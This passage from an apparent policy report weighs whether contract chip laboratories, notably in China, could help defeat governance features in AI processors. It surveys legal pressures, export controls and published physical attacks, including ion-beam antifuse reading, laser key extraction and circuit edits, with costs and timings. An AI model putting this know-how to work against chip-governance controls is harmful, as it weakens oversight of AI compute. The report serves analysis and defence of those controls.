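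A Chinese customer could probably present an attack on a governed chip as security testing. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips, citing calls by American legislators for tracking features in exported chips. Officials who already regard location checks as a security risk would have reason to hire a laboratory to find them, and little reason to punish it for doing so.

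If the laboratory discovered a weakness, Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021 would also limit whom it could tell. They forbid people to share undisclosed hardware or software vulnerabilities with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier, so the laboratory could warn Nvidia but not the US Commerce Department. The rules also require suppliers to report vulnerabilities in their own products to China's industry ministry within two days of learning about them, so warning Nvidia could lead to the ministry finding out.

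### Whether the Chinese state could compel a laboratory to help

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. It also allows intelligence agencies to ask them for necessary help. A contract laboratory in China would have no obvious legal basis for refusing if an intelligence agency asked it to open a governed chip.

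Lawyers disagree about how far the duty to assist extends. The law requires intelligence agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights, and some scholars read the duty as a general principle with no specific penalty for declining. But the law does penalise obstructing intelligence work. A company that depends on official goodwill for land, licences and permission to sell shares would probably not risk having a refusal treated as obstruction.

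A state agency may have little need to compel a laboratory, because it can pay for the work like any other customer, and the laboratory might never know that the agency was behind the order. China's state secrets law, whose revised version took effect in May 2024, may matter more. Commercial confidentiality already discourages a laboratory from warning a chip designer. Once officials have classified a project, such a warning would also be a crime, and an engineer who reveals the project risks prison.

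Chinese law also makes it risky for a laboratory to comply openly with American rules. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations from carrying out or helping to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets the victims sue. On 21 May 2025, eight days after BIS issued its guidance on Huawei's chips, China's commerce ministry warned that anyone implementing the guidance might be breaking this law.

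A mainland branch of MA-tek could face this conflict if a company on the American Entity List asked it to edit a chip. Accepting might violate American law, and refusing for that reason might violate Chinese law. The branch could avoid the problem by saying that its machines were busy or that the job was technically unsuitable, so the real reasons for refusals are unlikely to appear in any record.

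### Which instruments the United States controls

American controls on laboratory instruments are weaker than those on chipmaking equipment. Entry 3B992 on the Commerce Department's control list covers focused-ion-beam systems for repairing chips and analysing their layout if they can position the beam to within a micrometre, which any modern circuit-edit instrument can do. The same entry covers electron-beam and laser systems for probing a running chip.

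However, items in this entry can usually be exported to an ordinary commercial customer in China without a licence. They need one if the buyer is on the Entity List, if the instrument is for certain military purposes, or if it is going to a factory that makes advanced chips. A contract laboratory is normally a separate business in a separate building, so it may be able to buy an instrument that a foundry could not buy for its in-house laboratory. This loophole makes a contract laboratory more useful to an attacker with no access to a state or foundry laboratory.

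The United States has been stricter about high-speed imaging. In September 2024 it began requiring licences for electron microscopes designed to photograph large areas of a chip, with a stage accurate to better than 30 nanometres and the ability to join many images into one. These machines are the best suited to reconstructing a whole layout. Japan introduced a similar control the same year. Ordinary electron microscopes don't meet the definition and can do the same job more slowly, so the control delays a laboratory that wants to map a complete processor but doesn't necessarily stop it.

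Spare parts and software updates are also exports, so a ban on sales to a particular laboratory would gradually disable the instruments it already had. Ion sources wear out, and electron microscopes need regular maintenance. Chinese manufacturers such as CIQTEK could supply replacements for some of the equipment, though perhaps not for the instruments used to edit circuits on advanced chips.

### What WinTech Nano's documents reveal about imports

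WinTech Nano's offering documents suggest that it can still get advanced instruments. In October 2026 the company answered questions from the Shanghai exchange about why it needed more money so soon after its stock-market listing. The listing had raised RMB 297 million after costs, all of it for expanding the Suzhou laboratory. The company finished the expansion in March 2026, and by the end of June the new laboratory's ion-beam microscopes, transmission electron microscopes and nanoprobing systems were in use for more than 80% of their available hours.

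The company therefore equipped a new laboratory after most of the American restrictions were in place. Instruments that run that much also need parts and maintenance, so somebody is presumably supplying both. The reply also cites long purchasing times for advanced equipment as a reason to start building early. Export licences or manufacturers' order backlogs could be causing the delays, but the company doesn't blame either.

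WinTech Nano acknowledges in its April share-sale plan that Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea have a clear advantage in the industry's technology and equipment. It warns investors that tariffs and trade disputes could raise costs and discourage investment. Its registered business includes importing and exporting test instruments. But in the plan, the company doesn't list refused export licences as a risk or state how much of its equipment is foreign.

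It is therefore unclear how much the company depends on imports. Managers who expected to lose access to foreign instruments would probably have warned investors more explicitly. But a general warning about trade friction would cover such a loss, and a Chinese company has little reason to reveal a weakness to American officials.

WinTech Nano says that on 30 October 2026 the Shanghai exchange approved the new share sale to fund its expansion, leaving only registration with the securities regulator. Once the money arrives, the company will have to find out whether suppliers can still deliver the instruments it wants.

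### Are any of the laboratories on the Entity List?

WinTech Nano almost certainly wasn't on the US Entity List in April 2026. A listing would have threatened its supply of instruments and its work for American customers, so the company would have had to disclose it as a major risk. MA-tek and MSSCORPS, which work closely with TSMC, are also very unlikely to be on the list.

The evidence cited here doesn't show whether Sushi iST, Giga Force, CEPREI, CTI, GRG Metrology or MTT is a restricted party. CEPREI deserves the closest look because it belongs to a Chinese ministry. The US government publishes a searchable list of restricted parties, so anyone considering a laboratory can search for its name, though it may be listed under an unfamiliar English translation.

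The threat of being listed would most deter a laboratory with foreign customers and imported instruments. WinTech Nano has both and is about to spend heavily on more equipment, so knowingly attacking a governed chip would be a large commercial risk. A small workshop with one old ion-beam instrument and only Chinese customers would have much less to lose.

### Duties on paper and enforcement in practice

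The law sets out what a laboratory must not do, but it doesn't show how often anyone checks. The sources used here contain no enforcement case against a contract laboratory for analysing or altering a chip. They don't include a search of court records or BIS penalty orders, so such a case may exist. An investigation that ended in a private warning would not appear in public records.

Known prosecutions in neighbouring parts of the industry have mostly targeted traders and insiders. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 processors. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees, partly under the National Security Act, with taking secrets of its 2 nm process. One of them had moved to Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker. These cases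 show that both governments will prosecute when valuable chips or secrets are at stake, and that suppliers to the chip industry can also come under suspicion.

A case against a laboratory would be harder to build than one against a smuggler. Smuggling leaves invoices, shipping documents and payment records, and processors are bulky once installed in servers. A laboratory job may involve only two or three chips, which may no longer exist by the time anyone asks about them. Prosecutors would also have to prove what the engineers knew, and they would have little evidence of this if the laboratory kept no record of the customer's purpose.

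American investigators would need help from the Chinese authorities to get records from a laboratory in mainland China. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official permission. Even a laboratory that wanted to clear its name could not give its job records to the US Commerce Department without that approval.

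## Laboratory experiments that used failure-analysis tools against security features

Researchers have used failure-analysis instruments to read keys and other protected data from several commercial chips made at 20 nm or above, usually within two weeks and without the designer's layout files. None of the experiments described below extracted a secret from a chip at 7 nm or below. There is much less published evidence on rewiring security chips than on reading them. Some of the methods would probably still work on a current AI processor, but others depend on features it doesn't have.

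### Reading a microcontroller's key memory

The best-documented attack with an ion beam is on the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) that TSMC makes for Raspberry Pi at 40 nm. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team read the memory where the chip stores its keys. Each bit is an antifuse, a layer of insulation that the customer can permanently break with a high voltage to store a 1. The layer is about a nanometre thick, so the break doesn't show up in an ordinary electron microscope. Synopsys, which licenses the memory design, had advertised the memory's contents as "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack.

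The researchers looked instead for the electrical effect of the break in the insulation. The ion beam leaves positive charge on the contact above each bit. If the bit is programmed, the charge drains away through the broken insulation and the contact looks bright; otherwise, the charge builds up and the contact looks dark. Failure analysts use this technique, called passive voltage contrast, to find faulty connections. It requires removing the wiring above the memory, which destroys the chip.

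The team works for IOActive, a security company, and used the company's own instrument. The researchers needed two test chips and about three days to work out which spot corresponded to which bit. They could then read one of the memory's 24 blocks in about an hour. In a white paper on the same attack, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), they estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method and one to two days for each target chip.

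The attack cannot always recover individual bits, because two bits share each contact and the image shows only whether at least one of them is a 1. An attacker would still get the whole key if the neighbouring bits were blank, which the researchers expect to be common. Customers can defend against the attack by storing the opposite value beside each bit, so that every pair looks the same. The researchers suggest this as a stopgap and expect somebody to find a way around it.

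Older methods of reading antifuses are much more expensive. A commercial laboratory quoted the team slightly over $3,000 to cut out and photograph a single specimen, which would put the cost of a 256-bit key above half a million dollars. The paper doesn't mention whether the laboratory asked what the specimen was for. By contrast, the University of Washington rents out a focused ion beam for $200 an hour, plus $165 an hour for staff, so four hours with an operator would cost about $1,500. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) found universities renting out such machines from $50, but warned that using them takes a lot of training.

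Raspberry Pi had invited people to attack the RP2350. Nobody won by the first deadline, so the company doubled the prize to $20,000 and then received four valid entries, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*. An academic paper on the contest, also titled *Security through Transparency*, describes five other attacks, which use voltage changes, electromagnetic pulses or lasers to make the chip malfunction at a critical moment. They succeeded despite features designed to stop such attacks. An attacker therefore wouldn't necessarily need an ion beam to get the chip's secrets.

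### Reading programmable chips with a laser

A group at the Technical University of Berlin and its collaborators have concentrated on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer configures by loading a file. The file can contain a valuable design, so manufacturers let customers encrypt it and store the key in the chip.

In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (2017), Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues attacked a 28 nm FPGA by optical probing, which uses laser light reflected from a chip's transistors. They located where the chip handles its configuration file after decrypting it and read the decrypted data there, without extracting the decryption key. The work took less than ten working days, required no preparation of the chip, and didn't destroy it.

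*Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues, 2018) describes a second attack, which extracted a 256-bit key directly from a small battery-powered memory in a 20 nm FPGA. A laser slightly heats one transistor at a time, and the current from the battery changes by an amount that depends on the stored bit. Plotting the current against the laser's position gives a map of the key. The researchers used a Hamamatsu Phemos-1000 failure-analysis microscope and a single development board. They spent about seven hours finding the memory and working out the order of the bits, after which they could extract a key in less than 15 minutes. Their software correctly read all seven keys they tried.

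The attack avoided some of the FPGA's defences. For example, the FPGA can count restarts and erase the key after too many, which stops attacks that need many repeated measurements. But the researchers switched the chip off and left only the battery connected, so the counter wasn't running.

Lohrke and colleagues assume that an attacker will "most likely" rent the microscope "at a failure analysis lab or similar facility". Their own setup was available for $300 an hour with an operator. At that price, developing the attack would cost $2,100 and each further key about $75. Doubling the time to allow for problems would raise these costs to $4,200 and $150. Lohrke and colleagues don't discuss whether a laboratory would ask questions about the job.

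The group later showed that an attacker might not need to rent anything. A Phemos-1000 costs between $500,000 and $1 million. In *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout*, Krachenfels, Dietz and colleagues (2020) adapted a simpler laser station for less than $110,000 in total and extracted a key from the same type of FPGA. The scan took 7 minutes, compared with a little over one minute on the Phemos-1000. They already knew the order of the bits from the earlier work, so the experiment shows that cheaper equipment can repeat an attack but doesn't show that it would have been as good for developing one.

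*Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) describes using a laser to take a picture of all the values a chip is holding at one moment. This recovered a full key from a circuit that used masking, a defence that splits each secret into random-looking pieces. In *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), neural networks extracted keys from laser images of chips made with 20, 60 and 180 nm processes, which reduces the need to work out the layout by hand.

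### Changing a security chip's circuits

Published circuit edits against security chips are rarer. In 2013 Helfmeier, Nedospasov and colleagues described one in *Breaking and Entering through the Silicon*. They used a focused ion beam through the back of the chip to set its security fuses, which determine what the chip allows, to values of their choice. In a separate experiment, they tapped the processor's data lines from the same side and recorded decrypted data. Security chips often have a protective mesh of wires over the front, but it does not stop attacks through the back.

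This is the closest published result to disabling a control in a governed chip, because a licence check might also depend on a few stored bits. The same method would be less useful against Petrie's scattered off-switch.

Researchers have also used ion beams to cause errors. The survey *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) cites a 2015 experiment in which Li and colleagues made an FPGA decrypt data incorrectly in ways an attacker could exploit.

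None of these experiments involved changing a large chip and then running it at full power for months, which is the hardest requirement for unlocking AI processors. EAG Laboratories' edits at 7 nm are better evidence that somebody can alter an advanced chip and keep it working, but its customers were developing those chips and could supply the layout.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

In the most important recent experiment, *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) defeated existing voltage and clock sensors designed to detect tampering. They lowered a running chip's supply voltage until the chip stopped working but still held its data. They then read the frozen data by laser on one 28 nm FPGA and by electrical measurement on another, and extracted sensitive information from a protected encryption circuit in OpenTitan, an open design for security chips. They also built an improved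 clock sensor that withstood the attack.

It is unclear whether the attack works on newer chips. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* lists the company's UltraScale+ and Versal products as under investigation. UltraScale+ chips use a 16 nm process and Versal chips a 7 nm one, so the outcome would be some of the best available evidence on whether such attacks work on newer chips.

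Other researchers have found more ways to read data from AMD's 28 nm FPGAs. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) confirms that an attacker could use a laser to recover decrypted configuration data. AMD calls the attack "outside of the threat model" for these chips and advises customers to keep their systems closed. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* describes a similar weakness and gives the same advice. Owners can follow this advice to protect their chips from outsiders, but it doesn't help with a governed chip, because the owner may be the attacker.

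Two talks in October 2026 covered the use of failure-analysis methods on microcontrollers. *FEAL* (2026) describes using a laser to observe the instructions two commercial chips were executing and reconstruct their software. *E-beam Probing for Hardware Security Assessment of Data Leakage in Microcontrollers* (2026) reports reading stored data with an electron beam after exposing one of 256 parallel lines with an ion beam. The electron beam picked up the signal from a single operation. Optical probing usually needs many repetitions, and many chips limit how often an attacker can repeat an operation.

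The table lists the main experiments on reading secrets, from the oldest process to the newest.

| Node | Target | Instrument | Time | Samples | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | RP2350 microcontroller | Team's own focused ion beam | 1–2 weeks to develop, 1–2 days per chip | Two test chips for mapping; each target destroyed | Stored bits, read in pairs | Zonenberg and colleagues |
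| 28 nm | AMD FPGA | Laser probing microscope | Under 10 working days | No preparation needed | Decrypted configuration data | Tajik and colleagues |
| 28 nm | Two AMD FPGAs | Hamamatsu PHEMOS-X for the laser attack | – | Two boards | Data from a protected encryption circuit | Mitard and colleagues |
| 20 nm | AMD FPGA | Hamamatsu Phemos-1000, $300 an hour to rent | 7 hours to develop, under 15 minutes per key | One board, undamaged | 256-bit key | Lohrke and colleagues |
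| 20 nm | Same type of FPGA | Adapted laser station, under $110,000 | 7-minute scan | One board, undamaged | 256-bit key | Krachenfels and colleagues |

All of these chips have flat transistors, so current AI processors differ from them in design as well as in size.

### Smaller transistors

Optical attacks are the most likely to fail on newer chips. An optical instrument can separate details no finer than roughly the wavelength of its light divided by twice the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Lohrke and colleagues used 1.3-micrometre light and an aperture of 0.71, which gives a limit of about 0.9 micrometres. The best lenses, which touch the silicon, have an aperture of about 3.1 and a limit of about 0.2 micrometres, still too coarse to isolate a transistor on a 5 nm chip.

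Red light would halve these figures. But the University of Florida's *Lecture 18 Optical Inspection Principle* (2021) notes that an engineer would have to thin the silicon to 10 micrometres for visible light to pass through, and that many optical instruments don't offer a visible light source.

Poor resolution doesn't always prevent an attack. Tajik and colleagues successfully attacked a 28 nm chip with a resolution of about 1 micrometre. A laser spot that covers many transistors can still reveal useful information if only one of them is switching in a recognisable pattern.

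The 20 nm key extraction is less impressive than its node suggests, because the key memory's cells were unusually large. Each measured about 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, roughly ten times the width of an ordinary 20 nm memory cell, which is about 0.3 micrometres across. Lohrke and colleagues expect their method to need cells at least 0.47 micrometres across even with the best lens, so it would probably have failed against ordinary cells on the same chip. They calculate that it could work down to 5 nm if designers kept making key memories ten times larger than usual, but they caution that finned transistors may respond differently to heat.

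Electron beams are a more serious threat to small transistors than optical probing is. In *Electron Beam Probing (EBP)*, Asadizanjani (2024), a hardware-security researcher at the University of Florida, writes that they offer 20 times the resolution of optical probing and that an attacker could extract data from a chip below 7 nm in a few days. He argues only that such an attack is possible and doesn't report having extracted a key.

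The attack on antifuses might also work at smaller nodes. It only requires the ion beam to distinguish adjacent contacts, and the beams used for circuit edit can resolve about 5 nanometres. Zonenberg and colleagues believe the same physics applies to antifuses from many manufacturers and at many nodes, though they tested only one design.

Preparing the chip may be harder than reading it. The researchers polished the RP2350 mechanically because an early test with a broad ion beam had erased the data by setting every antifuse to 1. Milling small areas with a focused ion beam did no apparent damage. The newest chips must be prepared with ions rather than polishing, so an attacker would have to work out how to expose the memory with ions without erasing it, and would probably ruin some chips doing so.

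### A much larger chip and no layout

The main die of an H100 is almost 150 times as large as the RP2350, which measures about 5.5 square millimetres. That difference matters less than it seems for somebody reading a stored key, because the area that needs careful preparation could be just as small. The RP2350's whole key memory occupies 0.078 square millimetres, or 1.4% of the chip, and the researchers didn't care what happened to the rest. A larger chip would take longer to search, but memories have a regular structure that makes them easy to recognise.

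None of the teams needed the designer's layout. Lohrke and colleagues narrowed their search using a floor plan in the manufacturer's standalone design software, then looked for the spot that reacted to the laser when the key memory was active. Some work of this kind on AI hardware is already public. University of Florida's *Lecture 19 Optical Inspection Applications* (2021) includes slides on locating the processor cores of an Nvidia AI chip, although locating a core falls far short of locating a key.

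The teams could also load their own keys or patterns into a practice chip and see what changed, an advantage that someone attacking an AI processor would lack. Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100 during manufacture, and the buyer can't choose or look up that key. The attacker would have to work out the order of the bits in some other way, but could use the chip's public key to check whether a suspected private key was right.

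Changing a circuit requires much more knowledge of the layout, and research on reconstructing layouts is far behind current manufacturing. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on working out a chip's circuit diagram. Most of the papers on physically taking chips apart dealt with nodes between 180 and 28 nm. Only four covered FinFETs and none covered gate-all-around transistors, though another 39 didn't state the node. Even for an older 55 nm chip, *Hardware Security Evaluation of MAX 10 FPGA* (2019) estimated that the test-port logic contained about 60,000 gates and that reverse engineering it would be "quite challenging". By comparison, an AI processor has tens of billions of transistors.

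Features that chipmakers add for their own engineers could make the search easier. Most complex chips contain scan chains, which link internal storage elements so that a tester can set and read them. *Sensitive Data Extraction by Optical Probing of Scan Chains* shows that these can also help an attacker with a laser. The industry wants more such features. William Lo of Nvidia opened a meeting of failure analysts in November 2025 by calling for a shift towards test and diagnostics, including designing "probing-friendly architectures" earlier, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (2026). A designer of governed chips would have to keep the security circuits out of reach of these features, which would make faults in those circuits harder to diagnose.

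### Package, heat and electrical noise

The FPGAs that the Berlin group attacked sit face down in packages that leave the back of the silicon bare. Removing an H100's lid would give similar access. The chip would also lose its cooling, but this would matter little for attacks that read it while it is off or frozen.

Electrical noise would be a bigger obstacle to the heating method. The FPGA's key memory had its own battery connection and drew at most 150 billionths of an amp, so the researchers could detect a tiny change in current. An H100 at full power draws hundreds of amps. Lohrke and colleagues suggest that an attacker could scan more slowly and average many measurements when a memory shares its power supply with other circuits. That seems unlikely to work against a busy AI processor, though a chip with most of its circuits switched off would produce less noise.

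Packages with several pieces of silicon, or dies, are largely untested against physical attacks. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that most, if not all, physical attacks on language-model systems so far have involved single-die chips. It considers future attacks on multi-die systems equally realistic, but offers no experiment to support this.

### Meshes, sensors and other defences

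A mesh over the front of a chip is meant to detect anyone who cuts through it. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) explains that an attacker with an advanced ion beam can reach the circuits through gaps between the wires, or reroute the mesh so that it still appears intact. Attacking from the back avoids the mesh. The mesh also needs power to detect anything, so it can't stop someone from dissecting a chip that is switched off.

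*Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) describes a more exotic barrier, a proposal to embed an explosive compound in the silicon so that grinding the chip would destroy nearby components. The paper notes that all such barriers share a weakness, because attackers often have more than one chip and can learn from those they break. As an example, it cites a successful attack on a security chip with strong tamper protection.

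Defences against lasers have had mixed results. Ordinary light sensors are unlikely to detect the infrared light used for heating. Temperature sensors might, but they use too much power to run from a small battery. An attacker can polish off an opaque coating undetected unless the chip has circuits that check for it, which also need power. *Integrating Optical Probing Security Evaluation Framework Into ASIC Design Flow* (Parvin, Sill Torres and Drechsler, 2026) adds that many published defences require changes to the manufacturing process, which makes them expensive and often impractical.

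Lohrke and colleagues had more success defending their FPGA by adding noise, a small random current, to its battery line. At the higher of two noise settings, they could no longer see where the memory was, even with more laser power and an average of five scans. They estimate that the battery would still last 11 years, not counting the power used to generate the noise. Their prototype used an external generator, so a manufacturer would still have to build the circuit into the chip. They were also testing their own defence, and another team might try harder to defeat it.

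Attacks have also succeeded against chips made specifically for security. *Black-Box Laser Fault Injection* describes an attack on the ATECC508A, a secure memory chip that one Bitcoin wallet uses to protect its owner's funds. The attacker disrupted the chip with a laser and retrieved the secret data without any inside knowledge of the design.

### Encrypted secrets

Encrypting a stored key helps, but the chip must decrypt the key before using it. Tajik and colleagues exploited this by reading data after the chip had decrypted it. Zonenberg and colleagues still recommend encryption, as long as the decryption circuit is scattered among millions of ordinary gates, where it is much harder to find than a memory.

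Customers of AMD's 20 nm FPGAs can store their key in encrypted form, but every chip in the family uses the same built-in key to decrypt it. An attacker who extracted this family key from one chip could decrypt the stored keys of all the others. Lohrke and colleagues didn't extract it, but they point out that an attacker could often copy a customer's design without it, by moving the encrypted key and the encrypted file to another chip of the same family. The equivalent attack on a governed chip would be copying one processor's encrypted identity to another, so the encryption should depend on something unique to each chip.

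Zonenberg and colleagues think it is even better to give each device its own keys, or to use public-key cryptography so that the chip has no valuable long-term secret to store. Petrie's main design uses public-key cryptography in this way. Encrypting an AI processor's external memory protects the data and models stored there, but not the key inside the processor.

### How representative the experiments are

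The researchers chose their own targets and had good reasons to choose easy ones. Zonenberg and colleagues wanted a cheap chip with a large memory that they could program themselves and buy without signing a confidentiality agreement. An H100 doesn't meet most of these criteria. Academics also rarely publish failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the papers. We know about the erased antifuses only because the same project later succeeded.

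Published results in the wider field can be hard to repeat. Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce the main findings of 30 projects that had released software or data, and succeeded with only seven. Missing files caused most of the failures, and the survey covers reconstructing circuits rather than extracting keys, so it is not evidence against the attacks in the table.

University researchers and contract laboratories also have different strengths. The Berlin group knew how encryption circuits work and wrote its own software to interpret the images. A failure-analysis engineer may lack both skills, but probably has more practice at preparing advanced chips and access to newer instruments. An attacker could hire a laboratory for the physical work and do the analysis elsewhere. This would work better for attacks that produce an image than for attacks that require someone to experiment on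 a running chip.

The lack of published attacks on advanced chips is some evidence that such attacks are difficult. Phone processors are among the first products made at each new node, and many people want the data on phones. Yet the 2021 survey of mobile devices found that, judging by public information, attacks that open the chip to disrupt its operation had shown "limited utility" against phone processors.

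The best-funded attackers have no reason to publish. An intelligence agency that could read keys from a 5 nm chip would keep this secret so that manufacturers didn't fix the weakness, and so would a criminal group. Most of the published attacks took a few people days or weeks with a rented or second-hand instrument, and Krachenfels and colleagues cut the price of the equipment by at least a factor of five. A team with a budget of several million dollars, dozens of spare processors and a year to work could presumably get much further.

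A chip designer could learn more by paying a laboratory to attack one of its own AI processors. The designer could supply practice chips with known keys but withhold the layout files, which would show how much an attacker is slowed by not having them. Raspberry Pi learned about several weaknesses in its microcontroller by offering a modest prize. A contest for AI processors would have to offer far more, since few entrants could afford to destroy them.

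## Recorded cases of chip-breaking for hire

People have paid others to break the protection on chips since at least the 1990s, but no contract failure-analysis laboratory is named as a participant in the cases below. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of a textbook by the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, reports the closest case, in which pay-television pirates hired commercial reverse-engineering laboratories. In the better-documented cases, individual specialists or a company's own engineers did the work. Some of them probably rented an ion beam, possibly from an ordinary laboratory.

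### Pay-television smartcards

A satellite broadcaster sends the same scrambled signal to everyone, and a smartcard in each subscriber's receiver works out the keys that unscramble it. Anderson explains that these cards often all held the same secret key. A pirate who extracted it from one card could make unlimited counterfeits, whereas a thief who breaks a bank card can only loot one account. Pay-television piracy is therefore the best historical example of an attack on a shared secret, and it made enough money to pay for expert help.

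Early pirates used simple tricks, such as blocking the messages that cancelled a subscription. Card makers eventually moved the decryption into dedicated circuits, so pirates had to reconstruct the hardware. By the late 1990s, according to Anderson, some had commercial laboratories do this. Much of these laboratories' business came from chipmakers who suspected their competitors of infringing patents. Such laboratories delayer and photograph chips much as a failure-analysis laboratory does, but they deliver a circuit diagram rather than the cause of a fault. MSSCORPS appears to sell both services.

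Many of the laboratories were in Canada, where copying pay-television cards was not a crime until 2002, so a laboratory there could have knowingly helped a customer do it without committing a crime. Pay-television operators sued such laboratories in at least two cases, but Anderson doesn't name the firms or give the outcomes. His account is credible because he knew the field well, but it doesn't show what the customers told the laboratories. He adds that some laboratories are now in China, where outsiders find the legal system harder to navigate.

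The most heavily litigated case involved no outside laboratory. NDS, controlled by Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation, made smartcards for the American broadcaster DirecTV, and NagraStar made them for DirecTV's competitor, Dish Network. Wired's *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All*, published in 2008, reports that NDS didn't contest having extracted the code from NagraStar's cards. According to testimony reported in Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case*, NDS's own engineers in Haifa had reverse-engineered satellite cards.

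The two sides disagreed about whether NDS had then leaked the code to pirates. EchoStar, Dish's parent company, sought up to $2 billion. A jury awarded it $1,500, and an appeals court later awarded NDS about $18 million, according to Next TV's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear EchoStar Appeal In NDS Suit*. In the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Permanent Injunction*, dated October 2008, the trial judge wrote that both broadcasters' security providers "appear to have engaged in unlawful and anti-competitive conduct".

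Pirates mostly hired individuals. Wired reports that groups of Canadian dealers could afford to pay a programmer about $50,000 to reverse-engineer the latest cards. Pirate cards sold for about $200 each, so 250 sales would have brought in about $50,000.

The firmest evidence that someone paid an outsider to open a chip comes from a criminal case in California. Jung Kwak sold satellite receivers, and many of his customers used them to watch Dish Network without paying. When Dish introduced a new card in 2007, he and two associates looked for someone to break it. He admitted paying a third party $20,000 in cash for photographs of an opened card and offering $250,000 for the contents of its memory, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California (2010). He was sentenced to 18 months in custody for conspiring to violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

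Prosecutors didn't identify the third party. It was probably an individual, because Kwak also paid for a microscope for the work, which a working laboratory would be unlikely to need. Softpedia's *Receiver Box Business Owner Indicted for Satellite TV Piracy Plan* gives the microscope's price as $8,500. Prosecutors describe the photographs only as showing a card "purported to be" the new type. A customer who can't analyse a chip may also be unable to tell whether the results are genuine.

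Markus Kuhn, another Cambridge researcher, concludes in *Attacks on Pay-TV* that pirates will reverse-engineer any security chip within weeks if they see an opportunity. He also describes a way to make each extracted secret less useful. The broadcaster creates 300 keys in ten groups of 30 and gives every card one key from each group. Pirates who open 20 cards learn, on average, about 49% of the keys in each group. The broadcaster stops using those keys and has to replace only the cards whose ten keys have all been stolen, which is about 0.08% of genuine cards (0.49¹⁰).

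A similar scheme might suit a governed chip that uses stored keys to decrypt its licences. It would be less useful for location checks, because they require each chip to prove its identity with its own key.

### Tarnovsky and the Infineon chip

By his own account, Christopher Tarnovsky accepted a Canadian dealer's offer of $20,000 to repair pirate pay-television cards that the broadcaster had disabled. NDS, a pay-television security company, then hired him for $65,000 a year and was paying him about $245,000 by the time it fired him in 2007. He went on to run Flylogic, a consultancy that sold reports on how well chips withstood physical attack.

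In February 2010 he announced that he had broken an Infineon security chip used as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores a computer's keys. A TPM can also prove to another machine that nobody has modified the computer's operating system, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hope in Hardware* (2010). A governed chip would need a similar function to produce attested reports.

Tarnovsky got past the mesh of wires protecting the chip, then used a fine needle to read unencrypted instructions inside it while it was running. The project took six months according to *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* (Robertson, 2010), but about nine according to *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010). The reverse engineering would have cost about $200,000 commercially, according to Redmondmag's *Black Hat* (2010). Tarnovsky said that once he had worked out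 the method, he could get into a chip in six or seven hours.

He told Wilson that electron-microscope time cost $350 an hour. If he needed a microscope for all seven hours, each additional chip would cost about $2,450. His slides describe chips with features smaller than 220 nm, so these figures are a poor guide to the cost of attacking a 5 nm AI processor.

The hourly price suggests that he rented at least some of his equipment. His slides, *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (Tarnovsky, 2010), list "Find access to a Focused Ion-Beam workstation" among the preparations, which also suggests that an attacker might not own one. None of these accounts names the owner of the ion beam he used. The owner could have been a university, a commercial laboratory or an acquaintance, and may not have known what the work was for.

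Infineon had known that this type of attack was possible. Joerg Borchert, one of its vice presidents, told Robertson that the risk was manageable because "you are just attacking one computer". Each chip does have to be attacked separately, but Tarnovsky said the technique would work on every Infineon chip based on the same design, including some in satellite receivers and the Xbox 360, so an attacker would have to do most of the research only once.

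Some specialists need no expensive instruments. In a 2007 post on IOActive's website, Flylogic claims to have opened another manufacturer's protective mesh without an ion beam, using equipment that cost less than $100. The company reports success on chips down to 180 nm.

University ion beams can also be hired, for about $100 an hour according to Anderson. The blog Silicon Exposed (2014) describes a researcher taking a programmable chip to a campus laboratory, where the resident expert operated the ion beam for an attack on it. *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* (Skorobogatov, 2011) credits pictures of ion-beam work to a company, Semiresearch Ltd. The credit doesn't show who ordered the work or whether it was part of an attack.

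### The Chinese trade in "chip decryption"

Chinese firms openly sell a service called "chip decryption" (芯片解密). The customer sends in a protected microcontroller, and the firm returns the program stored inside it. Many microcontrollers store their program unencrypted and protect it only by blocking readout, so the firm can often extract the program by disabling that protection, without decrypting anything.

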